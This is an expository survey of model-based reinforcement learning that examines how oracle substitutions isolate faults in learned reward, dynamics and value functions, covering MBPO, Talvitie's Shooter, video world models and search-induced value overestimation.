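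Most of the critic's training batch is imagined, so these false rewards outweighed the real ones. The critic learned to assign low values to almost every action, and the policy stopped improving. On some tasks, the critic's estimates fell to around −10⁸. To correct the imbalance, the researchers rescaled each state variable and the reward to a common range before training, then converted the predictions back. On humanoid-stand, the predicted rewards became accurate, the critic's estimates rose, and the agent began to learn.

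The error measure in the first study could easily have missed this fault because it combined the next observation and the reward in one vector, then divided the norm of the total error by the norm of the true output. If the observation has a norm of 50, predicting a reward of 0 instead of 0.8 adds an error of only 1.6 percent.

The second fault was residual prediction. MBPO's model predicts the change in the state, s′ − s, and adds it to the current state. This is common practice because most variables change little from one step to the next. But on humanoid-stand, the model's predicted variance was much higher than on a Gym task where MBPO succeeds, so its imagined transitions were unreliable. Predicting s′ directly lowered the variance. Residual prediction can work well on other tasks, since Palenicek and colleagues' learned model also used it and came close to the simulator on theirs.

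The researchers tested both repairs, separately and together, on all seven failing tasks:

| Training targets | Model predicts the change in state | Model predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Original scales | Near-random performance | Near-random performance |
| Common scale | Modest gains, but low returns | Strong learning on five of seven tasks |

Direct prediction barely helped on its own, but it made a large difference once the targets had a common scale. With both repairs, the agent beat SAC on three humanoid and two quadruped tasks and kept MBPO's strong performance in Gym. It still failed on the two hopper tasks.

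Filtering out uncertain predictions did not remove the need for these repairs. Two MBPO variants use disagreement within the ensemble to detect bad transitions. M2AC keeps the half of transitions with the least disagreement and also lowers the reward of uncertain ones. MACURA, the method from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, rejects any transition whose disagreement exceeds a threshold. On humanoid-stand, both failed with the original model and learned with the repaired one, probably because networks trained with the same unbalanced loss can agree on a wrong reward. M2AC's penalty also cannot correct rewards that are already too low.

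### Why the perfect model could not separate the faults

As in the MuZero experiments, the simulator supplied both the next state and the reward, so it removed both faults at once. It has no training loss in which rewards could be neglected, and it does not predict changes in state. The recovery on the failing tasks showed that the model's output had been harmful, but the cause could have been wrong rewards, wrong next states or both.

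Separating the effects of reward errors and next-state errors would take two more versions of the agent. One would combine the simulator's rewards with the learned next states, and the other would combine the learned rewards with the simulator's next states. One-step rollouts make this easy, because the agent chooses its action in a real state, and the true reward for that action does not depend on the next state that the model predicts. If true rewards alone restored learning, the reward predictor would be the main problem. If neither version learned but the full oracle did, both predictions would need correcting.

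The repairs only partly replace this experiment. Putting all targets on a common scale changes how the model learns state variables as well as rewards, and its networks use mostly the same weights to predict both. The follow-up paper makes a strong case that the reward predictor collapsed on humanoid-stand and that this misled the critic, but it does not measure how much of the lost return on each task came from reward errors and how much from transition errors.

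Substituting a perfect model also could not show that training choices were the cause. The oracle replaces the learned model's outputs whether the errors came from too little data, too small a network or a badly scaled loss. A researcher who had only the oracle result might have tried to build a larger or more sophisticated model, even though rescaling the targets and predicting the next state directly was enough on five tasks.

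### The remaining gap: replay ratio and plasticity

MBPO did not consistently beat SAC even with a perfect model, so something other than prediction error must also limit its performance. One possible cause is the replay ratio, the number of training updates per real step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil give it as 20 for MBPO and 1 for SAC. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each real step, but it can make training unstable.

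However, the paper's settings also list 20 updates per step for SAC. If the two agents had different ratios, the comparison mixes the effect of imagined data with that of extra updates. If both made 20 updates, the ratio alone cannot explain the gap, although a high ratio could still be more harmful with imagined data.

Many updates can cause loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn new things after long training. A common remedy is to reset the network's weights periodically and retrain it on the stored data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil reset MBPO's actor and critics every 20,000 steps while keeping the learned model. On the two quadruped tasks, MBPO went from not learning at all to performing well above ordinary SAC. On humanoid-walk it improved but stayed below SAC, and on the other tasks where it had failed it did not improve. Resets also helped SAC, and SAC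 with resets still beat MBPO on most tasks. Resetting the learned model's weights made no difference.

These results fit a loss of plasticity, but a reset also erases whatever the critic wrongly learned from bad data. The follow-up study makes bad data the more likely explanation for the quadruped tasks. Repairing the model was enough for MBPO to beat SAC there, without changing the number of updates or the share of imagined data. A high replay ratio evidently did not prevent MBPO from performing well on those tasks once the data were good.

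Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, offer another reason to be careful with the plasticity explanation. They trained a model-free agent to make a simulated dog walk. To check its critic, they reset the simulator to stored states, let the current policy choose an action, and computed the critic's error on the true outcome. The error was larger than on stored transitions held out of training, so the critic was worse at judging actions that the policy now preferred but had not tried in those states. Its overestimation also grew as the replay ratio rose from 1 to 8 and 16.

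As a remedy, Voelcker and colleagues replaced 5 percent of each training batch with one-step predictions from a learned model, using actions from the current policy. Performance on the dog tasks then held steady or improved at high replay ratios, and periodic resets added little across the hardest tasks. Model predictions for random actions did not help. The researchers conclude that wrong values for untried actions are probably a major cause of instability at high replay ratios, and they find no evidence of harm from early overtraining in their agent.

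A perfect model in MBPO should provide this kind of correction too, since it also trains the critic on the true outcomes of the current policy's actions. But MBPO's batches contain 95 percent generated data rather than 5 percent, and the two agents differ in many other ways. Neither study tested whether a smaller share of perfect data would have closed the gap with SAC.

The hopper tasks are the clearest evidence that model error is not the only problem. The agent fell short of SAC there with both the repaired model and the simulator. The follow-up paper attributes part of the gap to a contact sensor whose readings jump abruptly and are hard to predict. Without this sensor, the agent with the repaired model matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop. But the simulator predicts the sensor perfectly, so the difficulty of predicting it cannot explain why the agent also did worse than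 SAC with the simulator.

To identify the cause, an experimenter could keep using the simulator as the model and vary the number of updates, the share of simulated data and the use of resets, while giving SAC the same number of updates and resets. If the gap closed at one update per step, the replay ratio would be the likely cause. If it closed only with resets, that would suggest lasting damage to the actor or critic, which bad model predictions could not have caused because the simulator supplies the true dynamics.

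## Isolating the reward predictor

A reward predictor learns from real states, but in an imagined rollout it has to score states predicted by the dynamics model. On real states the task looks easy. In a synthetic control problem, Timor and colleagues trained reward and dynamics models on growing amounts of data and tested them on held-out transitions. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of about nine, but the dynamics error by a factor of only 1.3. But all the test states were real. A predicted state can contain things that never occur in the environment, such as half an explosion, and real data cannot show what reward such a state should get.

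Giving the agent the true reward function does not necessarily help. That function is correct for every state the environment can reach, but it may return anything for other states.

### Rewards for a flawed model

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) uses Shooter, a simple game in which a spaceship fires at three targets, to illustrate the problem. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and earns 20 points for hitting the middle of a target or 10 for hitting it elsewhere. The two kinds of hit produce explosions of different shapes. The transition model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below the target, the model predicts a malformed explosion.

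A reward function written by someone who knows the rules would look for the real explosions and return 0 for the malformed one. Suppose a bullet hits the middle of a target four steps after the shot, with a discount of 0.9. The shot's true value is −1 + 0.9⁴ × 20, or about 12.1, but the planner scores it at −1, so the predicted return gives no reason to fire. To plan well with this model, the agent needs a reward predictor that returns 20 for the malformed explosion.

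The usual error bounds add the reward error on real states to a term for wrong predicted states, which treats every wrong state as if its reward were as wrong as possible. Talvitie instead runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions and compares their rewards at each step:

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(ŝₜ, aₜ)|

The sum runs over the steps of the rollout, where sₜ is the real state and ŝₜ is the predicted one. Talvitie calls this the hallucinated reward error. It is the reward part of the planning-score error before it is split into a reward term and a dynamics term. Talvitie proves that it bounds the error in the predicted return at least as tightly as a corresponding standard bound. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and a rollout policy that ignores the current state, such as a random one. A model that predicts wrong images can still have a small hallucinated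 reward error if the rewards match.

This suggests training the predictor on the model's predicted states. The experimenter starts the model and the environment in the same state, applies the same actions to both, and pairs each predicted state with the environment's reward at that step. In Shooter, the training data then pair the malformed explosion with a reward of 20. *MOBODY* (2025) uses a related method, training its reward model on both real and predicted next states because only predicted ones are available when the agent uses the reward model.

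Talvitie tested three reward functions in three versions of Shooter. The planner tried each action in 50 random rollouts of 20 steps and chose the action with the highest average return. These are the results with a transition model that had learned to correct its own earlier errors:

| Version of Shooter | True reward function | Learned from real states | Learned from predicted states |
|---|---|---|---|
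| Model can predict every pixel | Slightly below a perfect model | Better | Close to a perfect model |
| Targets' centres move unpredictably for the model | Worst of the three | Better | Best |
| Patch too small to predict explosions | Fails | Poor | Close to a perfect model |

The true reward function performed worst each time. Even the predictor trained only on real states did better, because it happened to generalize usefully to malformed images. Talvitie calls this generalization a coincidence, since nothing in the predictor's training encouraged it. Even with better reward predictions, the agent still failed when its transition model was trained only on real states and the patch was too small.

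Changing the reward function in this experiment also changes the transition model's training data, because each round of training collects new data partly by following the current plan. To isolate the reward predictor, an experimenter would have to freeze the transition model first. The method also needs an environment that can start from a chosen state, and chance events can pair a state with the wrong reward. For example, if a ghost turns left in the model but right in the game, the predictor may learn the wrong reward for a plausible state.

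Talvitie's result implies that replacing a learned reward predictor with the true reward function can lower an agent's return even if the predictor is less accurate on real states, because the predictor may be better suited to the transition model's errors.

### What each reward swap isolates

An experimenter can choose the source of the rewards and the source of the states separately. Suppose a shot has just hit the middle of a target in Shooter. A predictor trained on real states might return 19 for the real explosion and 4 for the malformed one, which gives four combinations:

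| Reward function | States it scores | Reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Predicted | 4 | −16 |
| True | Predicted | 0 | −20 |
| Learned | Simulator | 19 | −1 |
| True | Simulator | 20 | 0 |

Using the true reward on predicted states tests the predictor on the inputs it receives, but does not correct errors in those inputs. In the example, this swap makes the error larger. It is possible only if the experimenter can compute the true reward from what the model predicts. This may be easy if the model predicts positions and velocities, but the experimenter cannot apply a game's scoring rules to MuZero's internal states.

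The true function can also far outperform a learned one on predicted states. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024) reports a similar swap for the terminal function, which determines whether an episode has ended. In one maze task, the agent scored 60.2 with the true function and 0 with a learned one.

Applying the learned reward predictor to simulator states removes the effect of errors in predicted states. Any remaining difference from the version with true states and true rewards comes from the predictor's errors on real states. This test would reveal the reward-scale fault in MBPO, because that predictor gave wrong rewards even for actions in real states. The experimenter needs a simulator that can start from the agent's current state and produce states in the format the predictor requires.

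Using the true reward on simulator states corrects both kinds of error, so it does not isolate the reward predictor. The simulator can replace the transition model completely, or it can supply only the rewards for the imagined actions while the policy and value function still receive predicted states, as in the experiment proposed for Procgen. In the second version, the agent would get 20 points for the shot even though its model still predicts a malformed explosion. Talvitie's predictor learns to reproduce these rewards.

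Removing the reward predictor altogether tests whether the agent can do without it. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a Sokoban agent whose model predicted only images did worse than the original at first, but came close to it after three billion steps. Its policy network could learn to use the imagined images directly, which a planner that adds up predicted rewards could not do.

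Without a swap, it is hard to tell whether bad reward predictions cause bad behaviour. *DreamSmooth* (2023) studied DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on imagined trajectories. In a robot-desk environment, the reward predictor often missed the completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first. The paper suggests that reward prediction was the bottleneck. But an agent that rarely finishes the second task also gives its predictor few examples to learn from, so the bad behaviour could also have caused the bad predictions.

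### Generated video has no true reward function

A video world model generates the camera images that would follow a robot's actions, so a robot policy can practise in these images instead of the real world. *WorldGym* (2025) explains that an ordinary simulator can compute success from the positions of objects, but a video model has no such reward function. The researchers therefore showed generated frames to GPT-4o, a vision-language model, and asked whether the robot had completed the task.

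In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside seven video models and tested them in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. All the policies started from the same imitation-trained policy. The two tasks were pressing a bell and repositioning a bottle.

| Policy training | Bell | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Best result in a video model | 75.0% | 70.7% |
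| Reinforcement learning in the simulator | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Jin and colleagues warn against treating the 12-point and 8-point gaps between the last two rows as the value of a perfect reward. Training in the simulator changes the dynamics as well as the reward. The simulator's success test reads the internal positions of objects, which a generated video does not contain, so a reward-only oracle would need a reliable way to reconstruct those positions from the generated images.

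Even a judge that correctly reports what the video shows can reward a failure. *WoVR* (2026) describes long imagined rollouts that end in success when the same attempt would really fail. The opposite error occurs in Shooter, where the true reward function misses a success. *WoVR* reduces the problem by starting rollouts close to critical moments, such as contact with an object, so that fewer errors accumulate beforehand. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate model to estimate how reliable each eight-frame piece of video is, and adjusts the reward accordingly.

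### Same dynamics, different rewards

Researchers can still keep the video model fixed and compare imperfect reward models. Jin and colleagues tried three with each video model. One was a small network trained on simulator data, another was a general vision-language model without further training, and the third measured how closely an image resembled the goal. The video and reward models stayed frozen while the policy learned. Averaged over the seven video models, the success rates were:

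| Reward model | Bell | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Vision-language model | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Image similarity | 60.7% | 60.9% |

On the bell task, changing the reward model moved the success rate by 3 to 13 points, depending on the video model. With the reward model fixed, the best and worst video models differed by 21 to 22 points. The choice of video model mattered more among these options, but the comparison does not measure how much a perfect reward would add. The researchers trained each combination only once and reported the checkpoint that did best on the evaluation episodes. They note that a reward model may be more accurate on one video model's images than on another's, so changing the video model can also change the quality of the rewards.

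Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *World-Env*, varied both the video model and the reward predictor on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained the video model either on successful human demonstrations alone or on those demonstrations plus data that included failures. For rewards, they used either a vision-language model's yes-or-no answers or scores from a reward head, a small trained network added to the same kind of model.

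| LIBERO suite | Basic video model: untrained → trained reward | Better video model: untrained → trained reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 68.4 → 68.8% | 79.8 → 86.4% |
| Object | 75.2 → 76.4% | 81.8 → 86.6% |
| Spatial | 73.2 → 74.4% | 78.4 → 87.6% |
| Long | 42.2 → 43.8% | 44.6 → 57.8% |

The trained reward head added at most 1.6 points with the basic video model, but between 4.8 and 13.2 points with the better one. An experimenter who tested only the basic video model would have concluded that the reward model hardly mattered. However, the reward model also determines when an episode ends, so part of the gain may come from stopping at the right time.

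A vision-language model can be a poor reward function. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy was trained only on such a model's judgments. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never learned to complete the task because the model often predicted success too early. Changing the reward model can also affect the dynamics if the two share a network. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adds a reward head to its video model and finds that the head evaluates generated frames more accurately than the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. Training the head and the video model together also improves the video. Comparing the head with Qwen3-VL on the same frames isolates the reward, but retraining the video model without the head also changes the video.

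### Replaying imagined actions

*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the rewards in generated video agreed with what the same actions would have achieved in reality. The method trains a video model to match recorded robot movements more closely over several seconds. A separate classifier labels whether the robot has succeeded in the generated video.

The first test ran the classifier on 500 videos from the simulator, which corresponds to using the learned reward on simulator states. The classifier labeled 468 videos correctly. It labeled 24 of 224 failures as successes and 8 of 276 successes as failures.

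The replay test used policies from three points in training on a task where the robot places a bowl on a plate. At each point, the researchers recorded 512 imagined attempts per video model. They then reset the simulator to each attempt's starting state, replayed the recorded actions, and compared the classifier's label for the generated video with the result of the simulator's own success test. The table gives the macro-F1 score, which averages accuracy scores for successes and failures and is 100 for perfect agreement.

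| Video model | Training round 0 | Training round 25 | Training round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.36 | 68.41 | 80.33 |
| Ctrl-World, another video model | 64.52 | 69.42 | 80.52 |
| GroundedDream | 69.99 | 73.18 | 86.17 |

At round 50, the rewards in GroundedDream agreed with the simulator more closely than those in the original video model, by 86.17 to 80.33. The replay score does not distinguish between two causes of disagreement. The video may show the bowl on the plate when the robot would have dropped it, or the video may be right and the classifier may misjudge it.

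The policies also differ, and each acted in its own video model, so the three rows compare different sets of actions. Agreement in the original video model rose by 17 points during training, even though the video model and the classifier were frozen and only the policy's behaviour changed. At round 50, agreement differs by about 6 points between the two video models, and the policies could account for some or all of that difference.

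Another test in the paper avoids this problem by giving every video model the same 500 recorded action sequences and using the same classifier. The classifier scores a randomly chosen successful sequence above a randomly chosen failed one 85 percent of the time with GroundedDream's video and 71 percent of the time with the original model's. This is good evidence that better dynamics make the rewards more accurate, but it does not show how many of the remaining errors come from the classifier.

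To separate these errors, the researchers could show the same classifier a simulator video of each replayed attempt. If it misjudged only the generated video, that video would be the likely cause. If it misjudged both in the same way, the classifier would be the more likely cause.

Human judgment of the generated video can replace the missing true reward function. Liu and colleagues had people label whether the robot lifted the bowl, both in generated videos and in simulator videos of the same actions. The labels matched in 23 of 30 cases for GroundedDream and in 20 of 30 for the original model. This test did not use the classifier, so apart from labelling mistakes, GroundedDream's 7 mismatches are errors in the generated video.

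## Isolating the value function and the planner

A simulator can supply true next states and rewards, but the true value of a state also depends on how the agent acts afterwards. An experimenter therefore has to choose which policy defines the true values before substituting them for a value function.

### Three true values for one state

An agent that searches has a current policy, which it follows when it acts on its policy network alone, and a search policy, which it follows when the planner picks each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested one MuZero network on Ms. Pacman with and without search throughout training, and it consistently scored higher with search. The true value of a state therefore depends on whether it is defined under the current policy, the search policy or the optimal policy.

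A value oracle gives the true expected return under one specified policy. Suppose the Minipacman agent would earn 4 points from its current position with its policy network alone, 7 with search and 10 with perfect play. If the value function predicts 7, it is 3 points too high for the policy network alone, correct for search and 3 points too low for perfect play.

Which oracle value function to use depends on the question. Many agents train their value function to predict the policy network's return, so substituting the current policy's values tests whether that training worked. The search policy's values describe the return the agent will actually get, but putting them into the planner changes the agent's choices and so makes the values out of date. Optimal values don't depend on the agent, but with exact dynamics they let it choose the best action by looking one step ahead. Substituting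 them therefore removes the need for deep search as well as replacing the value function.

The guarantee from a small value error also depends on whether the error is measured against the optimal values or the current policy's values. Sikchi and colleagues use the optimal values in their bound. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar bound for an agent that estimates its current policy's values with an error of at most ε in every round of training. Its value term is larger by a factor of (1 + γ²) / (1 − γ)², which is about 19,800 at γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, but the guarantee is much weaker for accurate values of the current policy than for equally accurate optimal values.

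### Substitutes for a value oracle

Researchers have three main ways to approximate true values:

| Method | Policy | Cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | Optimal | Feasible only for small problems | None, but the agent may be unable to earn these values |
| Long simulator rollouts | Any policy that can play | Many episodes per state | None if they run to the end, though the average is noisy |
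| Random rollouts from the end of the search | Random | Low | Usually far too low for a competent agent |

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) used exact solutions to check AlphaZero in Tic-Tac-Toe. The agent quickly learned to play optimally, yet its value network predicted a loss in some winning positions. The errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never visited in training, and search hid them.

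In larger games, exact values can also be used to find mistakes in play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared AlphaZero's moves in Connect Four with those of a perfect solver. AlphaZero chose optimal moves 79 percent of the time in 60 games against itself, but only 59 percent of the time in 56 randomly generated positions. The solver prefers faster wins, so a slower winning move may count as a mistake. AlphaZero had the exact rules, so the mistakes came from its networks or its search. Adding a training loss that pushed the policy prior towards the solver's moves raised the two figures to 85 and 77 percent. The search procedure and the rule for computing value targets stayed the same.

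Larger control tasks have no exact solution, so researchers estimate values from rollouts. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 state-action pairs per trained agent. For each pair, they reset the simulator to the state, took the recorded action, and let the agent play to the end of the episode, repeating this 100 times.

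Running those 5,000 rollouts is practical for checking a value function, but using rollouts to replace it during planning would take far more computation. The planner in that study scores 512 action sequences in each of six rounds, so it evaluates 3,072 end states per action. At 100 rollouts per state, choosing one action would take 307,200 rollouts. If the rollouts followed the search policy, each step would also require its own search.

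Random rollouts take less compute, and He et al. used them when testing MuZero's model. But in a game like Sokoban, random play almost never solves the puzzle, so good and hopeless positions can get nearly the same value.

### Random search with perfect dynamics and values

Chang et al. (ICML 2026) begin with an example in which the planner fails even though every prediction is correct. The environment is a chain of states with A actions in each. One action moves the agent forward, and any other traps it permanently. Only the last state gives a reward.

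The planner draws m random sequences of n actions. It scores each with the true rewards plus the true value of the state where the sequence ends, and picks the best. Only one of the Aⁿ possible sequences avoids the trap, so the probability of drawing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With 10 actions and 1,000 sampled sequences, the probability that at least one sequence avoids the trap is 0.63 at three steps, 0.01 at five and 10⁻⁷ at ten. When every sampled sequence ends in the trap, all scores are zero, so they don't favor moving forward over any other action.

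A planner that looked only one step ahead would almost always succeed, because moving forward leads to a state with positive value and every other action leads to a state with zero value. The long horizon makes a perfect value function useless. An experimenter who gave a ten-step random planner both oracles would see almost no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the learned parts were good enough.

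Practical planners search more effectively than the one in this example because they take some of their action sequences from a policy network and refine the best ones. The example still helps explain why many of them plan only about three steps ahead.

### Adding search to one agent and removing it from another

Chang and colleagues tested whether model accuracy determines how much search helps in practice by comparing two agents with similar networks and training losses. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model before every action. MR.Q also learns to predict next states and rewards, but only to give its value function and policy useful internal states, and it chooses actions with its policy network alone. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2.

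The planner is a model-predictive controller that looks three steps ahead and adds the value of the last state to the predicted rewards. It takes 24 of its 512 action sequences from the policy network and refines the rest over six rounds, much like the cross-entropy method. Using it in MR.Q was a training-time swap, because the planner also chose the actions the agent learned from.

The study measures model quality in two ways. Dynamics error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual internal states over the three steps, with later steps weighted slightly less. Unroll error is the absolute difference between the planner's score for a trajectory and the trajectory's true return, so it combines errors in the dynamics, rewards and values. In each cell below, the first number is for MR.Q and the second for TD-MPC2.

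| Task | Dynamics error (× 10⁻⁵) | Unroll error | Change in return with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-run | 3.0 / 4.4 | 12.5 / 12.2 | −263 / +158 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5.3 / 3.4 | 4.0 / 41.2 | −757 / +234 |
| Acrobot-swingup | 0.04 / 0.14 | 3.0 / 7.2 | −107 / +121 |
| Dog-stand | 8.6 / 4.4 | 15.5 / 3.7 | −238 / −349 |
| HalfCheetah (Gym) | 5.4 / 15.9 | 208 / 60 | −8,395 / +6,502 |
| Ant (Gym) | 4.8 / 11.5 | 137 / 539 | +166 / −1,901 |

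On walker-run, the two agents had nearly equal errors, but search lowered MR.Q's return by 263 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 158, out of a maximum of 1,000. Across the 12 Control Suite tasks, MR.Q had the lower dynamics error on nine and the lower unroll error on eight, yet search reduced its return on all 12 and raised TD-MPC2's on 11. The contrast was weaker on the five Gym tasks, where search lowered both agents' returns on three.

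Neither error predicts whether search will help, but model accuracy may still matter. The errors were measured on actions that the trained agents took, not on the hundreds of alternatives that the planner also scored. Each agent also learns its own internal states, so two agents with equal dynamics errors may not predict the robot's movements equally well.

### How search inflates the value function

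Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the value function. Like SAC's critics, it learns from a target that includes the value of the action the policy network would take in the next state. But if a planner collects the data, the agent observes the outcomes of the planner's actions instead.

Suppose the policy network would make a one-legged robot jump, and the value function estimates the jump's value at 15 when its true value is 4. An agent without search would jump, fall and correct the estimate, but an agent that searches may predict the fall and stand still. It then never collects the data that would correct the estimate, and the error spreads through the training targets to earlier states. This resembles the problem that Voelcker and colleagues found in a model-free agent, whose critic misjudged actions that the agent had not tried.

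Lin and colleagues use a six-state world to show how an overestimated value can do harm later. From one starting point, a one-step search always reaches the best ending, so the agent never visits the other ending and never learns that it has overestimated that ending's value. From another, the same overestimate leads the agent to the wrong ending. In real training runs, they compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns of its policy network over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15 percent too high for a one-legged hopper, 231 percent for a trotting dog and 2,159 percent for a running humanoid with hands.

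Chang and colleagues instead compared the estimates with the return of whichever policy collected the data. When MR.Q acted through the planner, its value function overestimated the return on nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest on Ant, the only task in this comparison where search helped MR.Q. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimates were large on the five tasks where search lowered its return.

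This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The value function learns to predict the policy network's return, so if the planner plays worse than the policy network would, even a perfect value function will overestimate the planner's return. The study also reports errors as percentages of the return, so an error of 20 points is 10 percent of a return of 200 but 100 percent of a return of 20. Agents that fail for any reason will therefore tend to show larger overestimates.

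Planning can also improve a value function by taking the agent to better states. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value estimates on a stronger agent's actions in the dog-run task. It reports that a TD-MPC2 agent trained without planning greatly underestimated these actions and gave almost every episode the same value. An agent trained with planning underestimated them much less.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

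The better evidence for overestimation comes from Chang and colleagues' fix for it. They trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, both in the training targets and when the planner scores the end of a sequence. As in MBPO's ensemble, the estimates differ most where data are scarce, so taking the minimum mainly lowers the value of unfamiliar actions. If the estimates' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54σ below the mean, which is 0.3 points for σ = 0.2 and 7.7 points for σ = 5. With two value functions, as in MR.Q, the reduction for σ = 5 would be only 2.8 points.

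The resulting agent, MRS.Q, is MR.Q with the planner, the ten value functions and a few smaller changes, such as no added exploration noise. The researchers tested it on more than 50 tasks with one set of hyperparameters:

| Agent | Search | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q + planner | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
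| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

A Gym score of 1 matches an older model-free agent, and the other columns show returns divided by 1,000. The repaired agent greatly outperforms MR.Q with the plain planner on Gym and on the humanoid with hands. On the Control Suite, it recovers most of the loss but still scores slightly below MR.Q without search.

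The ablations support the explanation. With two value functions instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands. When only the planner used the average instead of the minimum, the score fell by 0.33 and 0.19. On the Control Suite, neither change lowered the score by more than 0.04. The repair matters most on tasks where an episode can end early. Chang and colleagues suggest that it is less necessary on the Control Suite because rewards there are smooth and frequent.

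Giving TD-MPC2 the same minimum over ten value functions raised its score by between 0.02 and 0.11, though the 0.07 gain on Gym could be due to chance. TD-MPC2 still scored far below MR.Q on Gym, so overestimation explains only part of the difference between the two agents. The ablations don't include MR.Q with ten value functions and no search, so we don't know how much of MRS.Q's advantage over MR.Q depends on the planner. Search also greatly increases running time, from 16 hours for MR.Q with ten value functions to 53 hours for MRS.Q on HalfCheetah.

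Chang and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation matters more than improving model accuracy. Their experiments show that reducing overestimation helps a great deal, but they never gave MR.Q's planner the true dynamics, so they did not measure how much a better model would help.

### Scoring states and ranking actions

A value function that is right on average may still not help a planner choose between actions. Researchers have tested this on world action models, which generate a short sequence of robot actions and a prediction of what the robot will see afterwards. In best-of-N selection, the model generates N such sequences from the same state, and a scoring function picks one.

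Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much perfect scoring could improve Cosmos Policy, a world action model, in simulated kitchens (*Beyond Visual Quality*). They restored each state 16 times, executed a different candidate each time, and let the policy finish the task. A random choice succeeded 68.9 percent of the time. At least one candidate succeeded in 79.2 percent of the states, which suggests that perfect scoring could add about 10 points. The model's learned value picked a successful candidate in only 66.7 percent of the states.

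But each candidate ran only once, so a successful one may just have been lucky. If all 16 candidates had the same 50 percent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, even though it makes no difference which one is chosen.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, corrected for this with a held-out oracle. They continued each candidate several times, chose the candidate with the best results on all but one continuation, and scored it on the remaining continuation. This approximates a value oracle for the current policy, because it estimates the return from taking a candidate's actions and then following that policy.

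On three kitchen tasks, the single-run oracle gained 10.2 points over a random choice, but the held-out oracle gained only 0.9. The held-out figure underestimates the true headroom because three runs are too few to choose the best candidate reliably. With 17 runs per candidate on another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, the true headroom for Cosmos Policy was between 24 and 52 percent of the single-run figure, or at most about 4 points.

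The candidates were nearly identical, so there was little to choose between. In the kitchen tasks, they typically left the robot's hand within 0.15 to 0.35 centimetres of the same place. When Gao and colleagues shifted the planned movement by up to about 10 centimetres in different directions, the held-out oracle's choice beat the original plan by 4.5 to 16 points across four models and two benchmarks. The average shifted plan was worse than the original, so the gain depended on good selection.

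The learned value function did not help with that selection, although it distinguished well between states. After further training on the policy's own attempts, it scored states that led to success above states that led to failure about 90 percent of the time. Among candidates from the same state, however, the rank correlation between its scores and the candidates' success rates averaged only 0.01 over eleven kitchen test conditions.

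These two results are compatible. Suppose a robot is holding a kettle, and its three candidate actions succeed 88, 90 and 92 percent of the time. After it drops the kettle, its candidates succeed 8, 10 and 12 percent of the time. A value function that predicts 90 for every action in the first state and 10 in the second is never off by more than 2 points and separates the states perfectly, but it cannot rank the actions in either. When a value function is trained on a mixture of states, most of the reduction in error comes from getting the large differences between states right.

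Gao and colleagues also ran what amounts to a dynamics swap, giving the value function the real state after each candidate instead of the imagined one. Its choices improved by 0.1 points, with a confidence interval from −4.4 to 4.9, so prediction errors were probably not the main problem. A simple linear scorer trained to rank candidates from the same state did better. Its average rank correlation was 0.19 with imagined futures and 0.15 with real ones. The useful information was already in the model's internal representation, but the value output did not use it.

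The researchers then built a selector with two parts. The first judges the state by predicting whether the original plan will fail. The second ranks 12 shifted plans, but only when the first predicts failure. Success rose from 76.9 to 81.6 percent on held-out episodes of the training tasks, and from 62.6 to 69.8 percent on tasks the selector was not trained on. In a separate test of single decisions, the trained ranker raised success by 2.0 points, while choosing a shifted plan at random after the same failure prediction lowered it by 1.9. However, a ranker given only the current state and the direction of the shift did nearly as well on the training tasks, so the gain does not show that imagining the future was necessary.

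Ranking may be easier when the outcome is closer. *MA-WAM* (2026) tested how well a model for teams of agents ranked eight candidates per state, compared with their true returns over the next eight steps. The model ordered 58 to 74 percent of candidate pairs correctly, depending on the setting, where chance would give 50 percent.

### When the planner is the limit

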